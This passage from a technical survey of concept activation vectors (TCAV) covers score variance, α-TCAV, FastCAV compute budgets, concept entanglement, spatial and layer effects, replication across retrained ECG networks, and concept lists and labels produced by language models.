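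The number of runs needed varies between networks, but it has an upper limit for any chosen standard error. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the standard error of the mean over $s$ runs cannot exceed $0.5/\sqrt{s}$. The 500 runs that Kim and colleagues use therefore keep the standard error below 0.023. Most analyses need far fewer, and a pilot of 10 or 20 runs is enough to estimate the variance and calculate how many are needed.

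Extra runs average out the variation from the random examples, but not from the choice of concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau found that larger sets of concept examples made the CAV and the sensitivities more stable, though the effect on the TCAV score was less regular.

### One large run with a smoother count

Splitting the examples leaves fewer for each CAV, which makes it less accurate, so more of the signs are wrong and the average score moves towards 0.5. The variance does not show this error. Schnoor and colleagues therefore recommend fitting one CAV to all the available examples. To prevent borderline inputs from making the score unstable, they replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. In their method, α-TCAV, an input with sensitivity $S$ contributes $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $x$. $\Phi(x)$ rises smoothly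 from near 0 for large negative $x$, through 0.5 at $x = 0$, to near 1 for large positive $x$.

The parameter $\alpha$ determines how steep the rise is. A very large $\alpha$ reproduces the ordinary TCAV count, and an $\alpha$ near zero gives every input a score of 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues single out two values in between. They assume that the estimated sensitivity of a given input follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ now counts all the examples that go into the CAV. The two values are

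$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-1}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha^\dagger = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{\sigma} .$$

Using $\alpha^*$ gives the same average score as splitting the examples among $s$ runs. With $\alpha^\dagger$, the score is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior opinion about $\mu$.

One of their examples has $\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma = 0.4$ and $s = 5$. The true sensitivity is positive but only 0.4 standard errors above zero, even with all the examples in one CAV. A single run gets the sign right with probability $\Phi(0.4) = 0.66$. It scores the input as 0 or 1, so the variance is 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.23.

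With five runs, each CAV uses a fifth of the examples, so the standard error is $\sqrt{5}$ times as large and the sensitivity is $0.4/\sqrt{5} = 0.18$ standard errors above zero. Each run gives the correct sign with probability $\Phi(0.18) = 0.57$, and averaging the five runs reduces the variance to 0.57 × 0.43/5, or about 0.05. The $\alpha^*$ score also has a mean of 0.57, but its variance is 0.031, about 36% lower, and it requires one CAV instead of five.

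The table also shows the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the correct answer. The correct answer is 1 because the true sensitivity is positive. The last column repeats the calculation for a clear effect, three standard errors above zero.

| Score | Mean | Variance | Mean squared error | Mean squared error for a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.001 |
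| Average of five runs | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.024 |
| α-TCAV with $\alpha^*$ | 0.57 | 0.031 | 0.22 | 0.014 |
| α-TCAV with $\alpha^\dagger$ | 0.61 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.003 |

Stability alone is a poor reason to split a fixed set of examples. In the weak case, splitting makes the score more stable by keeping it near 0.5. Always answering 0.5 would give a mean squared error of 0.25, and even the best score in this case is hardly better than that. In the clear case, a single run is almost always right, while the average of five runs has a mean of 0.91 and a much larger error.

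### From one input to a class

These calculations concern one input, and a class contains inputs with different gradients and therefore different standard errors. Schnoor and colleagues divide each sensitivity $S_i$ by its own standard error $\tau_i$ and average the results over the $m$ inputs of the class:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\kappa \frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right) .$$

Setting $\kappa = 1$ corresponds to $\alpha^\dagger$, and $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ corresponds to $\alpha^*$.

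When the CAV comes from subtracting means, $\tau_i$ is easy to estimate. The analyst takes the dot product of the input's gradient with the activations of every example, divides the variance within each of the two sets by the size of that set, adds the two results and takes the square root. For the second zebra in the invented network, the gradient is (1, −0.6). The dot products are 0.4, 0.8 and 3.0 for the striped pictures and −0.8, 1.4 and 1.8 for the random ones. Their means differ by 0.6, and the standard error $\tau_i$ is 1.14. The 0.6 is five times the earlier sensitivity of 0.12 because this CAV has not been scaled to length one, but the scaling cancels in $S_i/\tau_i$. The picture therefore contributes $\Phi(0.6/1.14) = 0.70$ instead of a full vote.

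Over all five zebras, the α-TCAV score with $\kappa = 1$ is 0.74, compared with 0.8 for ordinary TCAV. Replacing the same random picture as before lowers the ordinary score by 0.20, to 0.6, but the smoother count used by α-TCAV limits the drop to 0.06, giving 0.68. Three pictures per set are far too few for a reliable standard error.

Schnoor and colleagues prove that the class-level $\alpha^*$ score also has the same mean as the average of $s$ runs, and that its variance is no larger. The proof assumes that the CAVs follow a normal distribution with known covariance, so the guarantee may not hold exactly when the covariance is estimated.

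They tested the method on the bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten species and 40, 160 or 400 examples, and redrew the examples 250 times in each setting. The $\alpha^*$ score had the lowest variance and ordinary TCAV the highest. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so an analyst who only wants to know which attribute matters most gains little from the smoother count.

The bird experiment also shows that smoothing cannot remove bias in the examples. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV for the attribute partly represents the species. Schnoor and colleagues constructed a second reference CAV by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species. Measured against this reference, the error of some smoothed scores rose slightly as the number of examples grew, because the scores became more precise estimates for the wrong direction. The same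 would happen with "striped" if savannah appeared in the striped pictures.

### Where the two recommendations conflict

The disagreement about splitting examples among runs depends mostly on which examples are scarce. In the analysis by Schnoor and colleagues, the concept examples and random examples are both limited and are divided among the runs, so each CAV becomes less accurate as runs are added. In ordinary TCAV, every run uses all the concept examples, and the supply of random pictures is almost unlimited, so an analyst can fit 20 CAVs with 300 random pictures each instead of dividing 300 pictures among 20 runs.

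With unlimited random pictures, repeated runs become less useful because the only remaining variance comes from the concept examples, and every run shares it. α-TCAV has the considerable advantage that its standard error $\tau_i$ includes this variance.

The recommendations also have different aims. Wenkmann and Garreau want the score to be reproducible and say that their analysis does not determine which method is most accurate. Schnoor and colleagues want the score to measure how certain the sign of the sensitivity is. For a random concept, the true mean sensitivity is zero, and the $\alpha^\dagger$ score of a single input is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A single zebra image would therefore score 0.95 or more for 5% of random concepts. This simple rule does not apply to the average over a class, because the scores of all the inputs depend on the same CAV, so the analyst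 still has to compare the average with those for random concepts.

For CAVs computed by subtracting means, fitting one CAV to all the examples and reporting the standard errors seems better. However, the bird experiment covers only one type of network and one dataset. Analysts who use an SVM also have good reason to keep averaging, because much of the SVM's variance remains even with more examples.

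### Counting the fits

A CAV belongs to one concept, one layer and one draw of random examples, so the number of fits is

$$\text{concepts} \times \text{layers} \times \text{runs} .$$

An analyst has to fit one CAV for each concept, at each layer, in each run, so 50 concepts, 10 layers and 500 runs require 250,000 CAVs. The number of classes doesn't affect this total, because the same CAV is used for every class.

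Running the network takes much less work. One forward pass per picture yields the activations at all ten layers, which the analyst can save. With 60 pictures per concept and a pool of 1,000 random pictures, this takes 4,000 forward passes, regardless of the number of runs. The gradients are also reusable, because the sensitivity formula multiplies the CAV by a gradient that does not depend on the CAV. Each zebra picture therefore needs only one backward pass for all concepts and runs, but a different class needs new gradients.

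The five ResNet50 layers that Schmalwasser and colleagues examined have an average of 341,197 activations each per picture. At four bytes per number, saving the activations of ten layers this size for 4,000 pictures takes about 55 gigabytes. Saving all the CAVs would take another 341 gigabytes, but the analyst can discard each one after computing its sensitivities.

### Seconds per CAV

Fitting an SVM by stochastic gradient descent to $n$ examples with $d$ activations each takes time proportional to $Tnd$, where $T$ is the number of passes through the examples. Exact methods take time proportional to $n^2 d$ when $d > n$. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared three common implementations and found gradient descent the fastest for this purpose. Their method, FastCAV, subtracts means and needs only one pass through the examples, so its time is proportional to $nd$.

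Both methods were measured on eight image networks, with 60 concept examples and 60 random examples per CAV, using two processors with 48 cores in total. The times below are averages over several layers of each network.

| Network | Activations per layer | FastCAV | SVM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 206,169 | 0.4 s | 44.7 s | 112 |
| ResNet50 | 341,197 | 1.1 s | 135.4 s | 123 |
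| ConvNeXt-XXL | 753,830 | 5.5 s | 269.6 s | 49 |
| RegNetY | 1,869,479 | 8.2 s | over the time limit | – |
| ViT-B/16 | 140,560 | 1.1 s | 50.5 s | 46 |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 281,925 | 1.9 s | 69.0 s | 36 |
| EVA-G/14 | 696,298 | 4.7 s | 248.9 s | 53 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 899,653 | 6.1 s | 301.6 s | 49 |

Schmalwasser and colleagues report a speed-up of 46.4 times on average and 63.6 times at most. These figures fit a separate set of measurements for only the last layer before the classification, where the ratios average about 47 and the largest is about 60. The published times are rounded, which would explain the small difference. The ratios in the table are higher, averaging 67 and reaching 123, so the reported figures understate the speed-up over all layers, at least for Inception-v3 and ResNet50.

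FastCAV's 46-fold speed-up is relative to an SVM. Wenkmann and Garreau mistakenly quote it as the speed-up over logistic regression. In a smaller set of measurements that included logistic regression, FastCAV was about 300 to 1,300 times faster than logistic regression, depending on the network.

The results on this smaller set also cast doubt on the absolute times. For ResNet50, the SVM took 2.9 seconds instead of 135.4, and FastCAV took 0.016 seconds instead of 1.1. Schmalwasser and colleagues do not explain the difference. Averaging 120 pictures with 341,197 activations each requires about 41 million additions, which a modern processor can do in a few hundredths of a second, so the shorter time seems closer to what the calculation itself takes. The longer time may include reading the activations from storage. Wenkmann and Garreau ran all their experiments on a laptop, which also suggests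 that a fit need not take minutes.

### A budget for 250,000 fits

The times below are for the 250,000 fits on the hardware that Schmalwasser and colleagues used, assuming the ten layers are about as large as ResNet50's. Ridge classification fits a flat boundary by least squares, with a penalty on large weights.

| Method | Longer measured time | 250,000 fits | Shorter measured time | 250,000 fits |
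|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | – | – | 8.4 s | 24 days |
| SVM | 135.4 s | 392 days | 2.9 s | 8 days |
| Ridge classification | – | – | 0.31 s | 22 hours |
| FastCAV | 1.1 s | 3 days | 0.016 s | 1 hour |

If each SVM fit takes 135.4 seconds, the analysis takes more than a year, and FastCAV makes it feasible. At 2.9 seconds per fit, using an SVM is slow but feasible. Fitting can be faster still for specialised networks. For the chest x-ray network, an SVM fit took 0.44 seconds and a FastCAV fit took 0.006, so the same number of fits would take about 30 hours with an SVM or 25 minutes with FastCAV.

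Reducing the number of runs can save as much time as changing the method. For textures in ResNet50, ten runs with an SVM brought the estimated standard error down to 0.02. Using ten runs instead of 500 reduces the work to 5,000 fits, which would take about 8 days even at the longer time per fit. Ten runs are enough to estimate the scores, but a permutation test with a strict correction for multiple testing would need thousands of shuffles.

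The faster method, FastCAV, was more accurate than the SVM on new pictures for 43.6% of the CAVs, less accurate for 36.9% and equally accurate for the rest. The two differed by more than 25 percentage points in 2.8% of cases, and the SVM was better in about a third of these. At one layer of the network ViT-B/16, for example, the SVM reached 95% and FastCAV only 55%. An analyst should expect about five such failures among the 500 combinations of concept and layer in the budget. They are easy to spot, because 55% is barely better than guessing, and the analyst can refit those CAVs with another method. Ridge classification is a reasonable choice, since it averaged 93% accuracy on ResNet50, compared with 89% for FastCAV.

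FastCAV and the SVM give similar but not identical TCAV scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues used both in ACE, the algorithm that finds concepts in fragments of pictures, and list the four highest scores for each of three classes. All twelve are higher with FastCAV, by 0.01 to 0.10. For police vans, the top score was 0.88 with FastCAV and 0.78 with the SVM. We would expect this pattern if noisier CAVs push scores towards 0.5, although the two lists need not contain the same concepts.

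### Avoiding most of the fits

Subtracting means allows a further saving that the timings do not include. Write $z$ for the gradient of a zebra picture, $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for the activations of the concept examples and $r_1, \dots, r_N$ for those of the random examples. The sensitivity, before scaling, is

$$z \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z \cdot c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z \cdot r_j .$$

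The right-hand side contains no CAV, so the analyst can compute the dot product of each zebra gradient with each example once and save the results. A new run then only requires averaging a different selection of these numbers. Scaling the CAV to length one would not change any signs, so the TCAV score is the same with or without scaling.

For 50 zebra pictures, 4,000 examples and ten layers, this takes 2 million dot products, or about 0.7 trillion multiplications. Fitting 250,000 CAVs separately takes about 10 trillion additions, not including the sensitivity calculations. More importantly, the number of runs now hardly affects the total, because each extra run requires averaging only 60 new numbers for each zebra picture at each layer.

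Saving the dot products helps permutation tests even more. Testing 20 concepts at 10 layers for 10 classes with a Bonferroni correction required 8 million shuffled CAVs. At the longer fitting times for ResNet50, these would take 34 years with an SVM and 102 days with FastCAV. With saved dot products, each shuffle only reassigns 120 numbers per class picture. For 50 pictures per class, all the shuffles need about 0.5 trillion additions, which should take minutes or at most a few hours.

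The shortcut does not work for an SVM or logistic regression, where changing one example can change the weight of all the others. It also does not work for RCAV, which has to run the rest of the network again for every CAV and every input.

### Language models

For large language models, the forward passes may take more computation than the fits. Wenkmann and Garreau tested SmolLM2 for variance but did not time it, so this comparison uses a rough count of operations. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 1.7 billion parameters therefore needs about a trillion operations to process a 300-token text, and about 4,000 trillion for the 4,000 examples in the budget.

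The fits take much less computation than the forward passes, because an analyst usually keeps only one set of activations per text. If a layer has 2,000 activations, subtracting means for all 250,000 CAVs takes about 0.06 trillion additions. An SVM that goes through the examples 100 times needs perhaps 25 trillion operations, still less than 1% of the computation for the forward passes. In ResNet50, fitting the SVMs takes more computation than the forward passes. A picture takes about 4 billion multiplications, so 4,000 forward passes take 16 trillion. Going through the examples once for each of the 250,000 fits takes about 10 trillion, and an SVM goes through them many times.

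In a language model, computing time therefore depends more on the number of texts than on the number of runs, if the software saves the activations. If it recomputes them for every concept and run, it needs 3 million forward passes instead of 4,000. On hardware that performs 100 trillion operations per second, the small model would then take more than eight hours instead of 40 seconds, and a model with 100 times as many parameters would take about five weeks.

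## What a significant result still leaves open

If "striped" passes a significance test, the analyst knows that the direction fitted to the striped pictures affects the zebra score differently from directions fitted to random pictures. The usual conclusion, that the network uses stripes to recognise zebras, also assumes that the direction represents stripes rather than something that accompanies them, and that the zebra score depends on stripes. A conclusion about zebra classifiers in general further assumes that a network retrained from scratch would give the same result. Each of these assumptions can be false even when the result is significant.

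### A horse detector that never saw a horse

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fitted CAVs for 148 kinds of object in ResNet50. For "horse", they first fitted an ordinary CAV to 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without. They then collected 50 other pictures without horses that this CAV wrongly classified as showing one, and used them as the concept examples for a second CAV. The second CAV was therefore fitted without any pictures of horses. On new pictures, CAVs of this second kind had an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary CAVs. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine of 0.62, while the cosine between "sink" and "toilet" was only 0.44.

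The experiment shows that good accuracy on held-out pictures does not prove that a CAV represents its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also conclude that ordinary CAVs get much of their accuracy from things that merely accompany the concept. The cosine of 0.62 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Because the first CAV selected the mistakes, they all lie far along it, and a CAV fitted to them will tend to point the same way even if the first one is a good horse direction that sometimes makes errors. The pictures the researchers generated to match the CAV for "car" are more direct evidence, since these contained vegetation and stretches of road.

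Testing the concept on classes for which the answer is known is a useful check. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed the score of "dog" for all 1,000 classes that ResNet50 distinguishes. The score was about 0.7 for dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other classes. In several late layers, however, the scores had no clear peak for dogs.

### Entangled concepts

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV for one concept entangled with a second concept if it also separates pictures with the second concept from pictures without it. Formally, the CAV $v_{c_1}$ is entangled with concept $c_2$ if

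$$a^+ \cdot v_{c_1} > a^- \cdot v_{c_1}$$

for all activations $a^+$ of pictures that show $c_2$ and all activations $a^-$ of pictures that do not.

They studied entanglement with Elements, their synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes, by training one network on each of three versions. In the first version, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity in the first network and slight positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

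For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers of the first network, but in the second network "red" did too. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for "red" misleading because the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with a striped triangle and so is unlikely to have used colour. But every red shape in the second version of the dataset is a triangle, so a network that treated red as additional evidence for a triangle would not make mistakes either. One could test whether the network uses colour by showing it red striped squares, which did not occur in its training data.

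Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosine similarity between each pair of CAVs and checking whether the results match the expected relationships between the concepts. In ResNet50, for example, "hedge" was among the concepts most similar to "sidewalk", because many of the hedge pictures also showed a path or road.

Nicolson and colleagues applied the same check to a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. CAVs for medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate when contrasted with random pictures, and 60% to 75% accurate when contrasted with pictures that lacked the medical feature. The researchers concluded that they could not interpret the TCAV scores, even though many agreed across layers and irregular features scored highly for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. The CAV for regular vascular structures was most similar to the one for irregular vascular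 structures, with a cosine similarity of 0.11.

They suspect that the shared contrast is the cause. Both CAVs point away from the same pictures without vascular structures, so both may partly represent "has vascular structures". Relative TCAV, which would contrast regular and irregular structures directly, would avoid this particular problem.

Another remedy is to fit all the CAVs jointly, with a penalty on pairs that are not perpendicular. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on photographs of celebrities, in which beards and neckties often appear together. The penalty is $\alpha \lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2$, where each row of $C$ is a CAV and $I$ is the identity matrix. The entries of $CC^\top$ are the cosines between the CAVs, so the penalty is zero when every pair is perpendicular. After 300 further rounds of fitting, the CAVs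 were almost perpendicular and separated the pictures nearly as well as before. If $\alpha$ is too large, the directions become perpendicular but meaningless. Perpendicular CAVs are also not necessarily correct, since a network may really process beards and moustaches through many of the same activations.

### Patterns unrelated to the concept

A classifier can produce a misleading CAV even if no other property is more common among the concept examples. Suppose stripes add 1 to the first of two activations and leave the second unchanged, so the true direction is (1, 0). The brightness of a picture adds the same random amount to both activations, and it varies in the same way among striped and random pictures. Brightness carries no information about stripes, but the second activation indicates how bright the picture is, so subtracting part of that activation from the first makes stripes easier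 to detect. If the variance due to brightness is three times that of the other noise in each activation, and all the noise follows a bell curve, the best boundary has the normal vector (0.8, −0.6).

Suppose a network computes the class score as minus the second activation, so it responds only to darkness. Its sensitivity along the true stripe direction is 0, but along the classifier's CAV it is 0.6 for every picture. The CAV detects stripes very well, yet "striped" scores 1.0 in a network that ignores them. Collecting more examples does not help, and neither does balancing brightness between the two sets, because it is already balanced.

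Subtracting the means gives (1, 0), because the effects of brightness average out. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) recommends this method, which it calls PatternCAV and which has no settings to tune. Training a classifier finds weights that predict the concept label from the activations, whereas PatternCAV finds the pattern that best predicts the activations from the label. For two sets of examples, that pattern is the difference between their means.

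Pahde and colleagues compared the methods on pairs of pictures with and without a concept, which they made by adding timestamps to photographs of skin, brightening x-rays of hands and changing body parts of synthetic birds. They calculated the true direction from the difference in activations within each pair. At all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, PatternCAV's direction was closer to the true one than an SVM's, although the SVM was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

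Each species of synthetic bird had one defining body part, which the network had to use, so the TCAV scores should have been far from 0.5. PatternCAV gave scores of 0 or 1 in all three networks tested, while the classifiers gave less extreme scores in every network except ResNet18. The ResNet18 scores may be meaningless, since the CAVs did not localise the body parts well there, and every run scores 0 or 1 if only linear steps follow the tested layer.

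Pahde and colleagues also used CAVs to train networks not to rely on the timestamps. In VGG16, the share of the prediction that a heatmap method attributed to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with PatternCAV, but only to 55% with an SVM. In the other two networks, PatternCAV reduced it by two or three percentage points. ResNet18's accuracy on pictures with a timestamp rose from 54% to 73%, but its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84% to 76%.

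PatternCAV removes the influence of unrelated patterns, but not of properties that appear alongside the concept, such as savannah in the striped pictures. For example, the entangled CAVs for beards and neckties were PatternCAVs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found PatternCAVs surprisingly similar to classifier CAVs on ordinary photographs.

### Position in the picture

The 100,352 activations of ResNet50's last layers consist of 2,048 numbers for each of 49 positions in the picture. A CAV normally has a separate weight for each number at each position, so it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV spatially dependent if its dot product with a picture's activations is larger when the concept is in one location than when it is in another.

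To show this dependence, they calculated the length of the part of the CAV that belongs to each position, which they call its spatial norm. They restricted stripes to one side of the Elements pictures and greyed out the middle or the edges of real photographs. In both cases, the spatial norms were high where the concept had been visible. For the class "striped triangles on the left", "stripes on the left" scored highly, while the score for "stripes on the right" was often no different from that of a random concept. Spatially dependent CAVs can therefore also be used to test whether the network's response depends on location.

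Nicolson and colleagues recommend plotting the spatial norms of CAVs, averaged over several runs because a single CAV's norms are uneven by chance. In the melanoma network, the norms for "dark borders" were high only at the top. Randomly flipping the example pictures hardly changed the norms, but it made the CAV more accurate.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a similar oddity in CAVs for "building", which often responded to an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because it indicated an outdoor scene. Using the same weights at every position made this much less common. It also saves computing time by reducing the CAV from 100,352 numbers to 2,048, but the resulting CAV cannot distinguish left from right.

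### Different answers at different layers

A TCAV score describes the effect of a concept at one layer, but analysts usually want to know about the whole network. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a_1$ of one layer into the activations $a_2$ of a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs for the same concept consistent if, for every input,

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2 .$$

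Moving along the first CAV would then have exactly the same effect on the rest of the network as moving along the second. This is practically impossible in ordinary networks, which commonly include a non-linear step called a ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero. Raising an activation by 1 therefore raises the output by 1 if the activation was 3, but changes nothing if it was −3, and no fixed $v_2$ can match both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistency requires $f$ to be linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with each step along $v_1$.

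In ResNet50, even a later-layer vector optimised to match an earlier layer's CAV for "striped" had some error. An ordinary CAV for "striped" at the later layer had more error, and a random CAV had the most. CAVs for the same concept at different layers are therefore related but not equivalent. Hardly any network could meet the definition of equivalence, so it matters more whether the TCAV scores from different layers contradict each other.

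A concept's influence on a class can change sign between layers. In a network trained on the Elements dataset, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the CAVs recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at both. To measure how much the layers agree, Nicolson and colleagues take the share $p$ of layers at which a concept scores above the random average and calculate $|2(p - 0.5)|$. The result is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if six of eight agree, and 0 if they are evenly split.

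The average was 0.841 for 690 combinations of concept and class in Elements and 0.868 for 96 combinations in ResNet50. Choosing the direction at random at each of eight layers would give about 0.27, so the layers usually agreed. But 23% of the Elements combinations and 14% of the ResNet50 ones had a value of 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend testing several layers.

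In the melanoma network, "ruler" scored above the random average at one layer and below it at the last convolutional layer. This contradiction is less serious than it looks, because only linear steps follow the last convolutional layer, and Nicolson and colleagues avoid that layer in their other experiments. If researchers can add the concept to a picture or remove it, as with the timestamps, comparing the class scores with and without the concept tests more directly whether the network depends on it.

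### Five heart monitors

A finding can hold for one network and fail for another trained in the same way. Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) tested this in a small study of electrocardiograms, *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* Their network detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second sections from 84 day-long recordings. They tested three concepts (irregular timing between beats, abnormal beats, and distance to a change of rhythm) at three depths.

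All three are related to atrial fibrillation, so a CAV might just separate sections with the condition from sections without it. Jennah and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with CAVs fitted only to sections without atrial fibrillation. Six of the nine results stayed the same, one changed direction, one became significant and one was no longer significant.

They then trained four more networks with different random starting weights and a different order of training data, and repeated the controlled analysis on each. A plus or minus sign in the table shows whether the concept raised or lowered the score for atrial fibrillation relative to random CAVs. Brackets mark results that were not significant.

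| Concept | Depth | Original network | Four retrained networks | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | early | + | +, +, +, + | replicates |
| Irregular timing | middle | − | −, +, +, (+) | reversal |
| Irregular timing | final | + | (−), +, (−), + | inconclusive |
| Abnormal beats | early | + | +, +, +, + | replicates |
| Abnormal beats | middle | − | −, +, +, + | reversal |
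| Abnormal beats | final | + | (−), +, +, + | inconclusive |
| Distance to rhythm change | early | + | −, −, −, + | reversal |
| Distance to rhythm change | middle | (−) | −, −, −, − | replicates |
| Distance to rhythm change | final | − | (+), −, +, + | reversal |

Jennah and colleagues count three replications, two inconclusive results and four reversals. Their rule for a replication requires a significant result in all five networks, but they count distance to a rhythm change at the middle depth as a replication even though it was not significant in the original network. Applied strictly, the rule gives two replications and three inconclusive results. A reversal requires only one significant result in the opposite direction, but requiring two would give the same four reversals.

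The reversals could also involve very small effects. Each comparison uses 200 CAVs for the concept and 200 random ones, which can make even a small difference significant, and the signs do not show how large the differences were. The study shows that retraining can reverse a result, but with one architecture, one dataset and five networks, it does not show how often this happens.

When a TCAV score reverses between two networks, each score may still describe its own network correctly, because two networks can reach similar accuracy in different ways. An auditor who examines one particular network therefore doesn't need to retrain it. Retraining is necessary for a broader claim, such as that networks trained on these recordings rely on irregular timing.

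### The price of each control

The controls differ greatly in cost. The factors below are for an analysis that begins with 20 concepts at one layer of one network.

| Control | What it rules out | Extra labour | Number of fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples without a known second property | That this property alone produces the result | Up to twice as many examples | × 2 |
| Five negative controls (concepts that should not matter) | A procedure that finds everything significant | Examples for five more concepts | × 1.25 |
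| Eight layers instead of one | A result peculiar to one layer | None | × 8 |
| Five networks instead of one | An accident of one training run | None, if the training data are available | × 5, plus four training runs |

None of these controls rules out every alternative explanation. Removing one second property leaves all the others in place. The negative controls rely on the assumption that the network does not use them, which was a weakness of the sharks and aprons in the experiments by Pfau and colleagues. Cosines and spatial norms require no new fits, but someone has to inspect them.

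Jennah and colleagues would have needed 1,800 CAVs for the nine combinations without any controls. The random CAVs doubled this to 3,600, and repeating the analysis without atrial fibrillation doubled it again to 7,200. The four retrained networks required another 14,400, for a total of 21,600, twelve times the number needed without controls.

Applying all four controls in the table multiplies the number of fits by 100, from 200 to 20,000 with ten runs per concept. At the longer times measured for ResNet50, these fits would take about a month with an SVM or six hours by subtracting means, not counting the four training runs. The work of collecting concept examples increases much less, from 1,200 examples to 3,000 at 60 per concept, but fitting CAVs faster doesn't reduce it.

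Testing a concept in several layers or networks requires a stricter cut-off if one significant result is enough to report the concept. If the concept counts only when every result is significant and in the same direction, the extra tests make false positives rarer but real effects easier to miss.

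## Concepts supplied by language models or found by algorithms

Language models can now write the concept list, and models trained on captioned pictures can do the labelling. Other algorithms search a network's activations for concepts without a list. All of these methods save labour, but most require additional checking.

### Label-free bottlenecks

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the human annotator with two ready-made models. The language model GPT-3 proposes concepts, and the image-text model CLIP scores how well each concept fits each picture. CLIP has learned from captioned pictures to convert pictures and texts into embeddings, lists of numbers whose dot product is large when the text fits the picture. The procedure has five steps:

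1. For each class, GPT-3 lists the most important features, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. A program deletes proposals that are longer than 30 characters, that closely resemble a class name or another proposal, or that fit none of the training pictures well according to CLIP.
3. CLIP scores every training picture for every remaining concept.
4. For each concept, training finds a direction in the original network's activations along which the pictures' values follow CLIP's scores. The program drops any concept for which the match is poor.
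5. A final linear layer computes the class from these values, using only 25 to 35 concepts per class.

The directions in step 4 serve the same purpose as CAVs. Oikarinen and colleagues measure the match by standardising both sets of values, cubing them and taking the cosine. Cubing makes a value three standard deviations above the average 27 times as large as a value one standard deviation above it, so the match depends mostly on pictures that show the concept clearly.

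The ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, so labelling over a million pictures by hand would take billions of labels. Instead, the whole procedure took at most 20 hours on one graphics processor. The models classified 74.3% of birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network, and 72.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 76.1%.

Asking GPT-3 for things commonly seen around a class also helps avoid leaving out relevant concepts. For zebras, "savannah" is an obvious answer. But because GPT-3 isn't given the images, it can suggest backgrounds typical of a class but not details peculiar to one dataset, such as a timestamp that appears in one hospital's photographs.

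The method has changed little since. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reuses two of the three requests with GPT-4. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a similar procedure to chest x-rays, using a version of CLIP trained on medical pictures, and turns the scores into yes-or-no labels by sorting them into two clusters. This always puts some pictures in the higher cluster, even if hardly any pictures show the concept.

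For text, one language model can both propose the concepts and label the examples. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, have it list yes-or-no concepts, label a sample of texts and drop the concepts whose labels look random. They measure randomness by the entropy of the labels, which is highest when half are "yes". If they calculate it across texts, as the formula suggests, the filter would also remove a concept that is clearly present in half of the texts.

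### The price of a machine label

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts pictures, to label up to 1,000 pictures per concept. Labelling took about 2 minutes and cost $0.14 per concept, and naming each concept cost another $0.02. The total was therefore about $44 for the 278 concepts for the bird photographs and about $424 for the 2,648 concepts for ImageNet.

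A label costs about 0.014 cents at this price. A human label costs 0.5 to 0.7 cents, 33 to 52 times as much, at the speed and pay of participants in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

The price is low because GPT-4.1 labels 25 pictures at once, arranged in a grid. De Santis and colleagues found that it agreed with 69.5% of the human labels for 293 bird attributes when given the attribute's name and 25 examples, and with 65.9% when given only the name. Showing the pictures one at a time raised the agreement to 74.0% but took 25 times as many requests, which would increase the cost of the ImageNet labels from $370 to $9,250. At that price, about 0.35 cents per label, most of the cost advantage over human annotators disappears.

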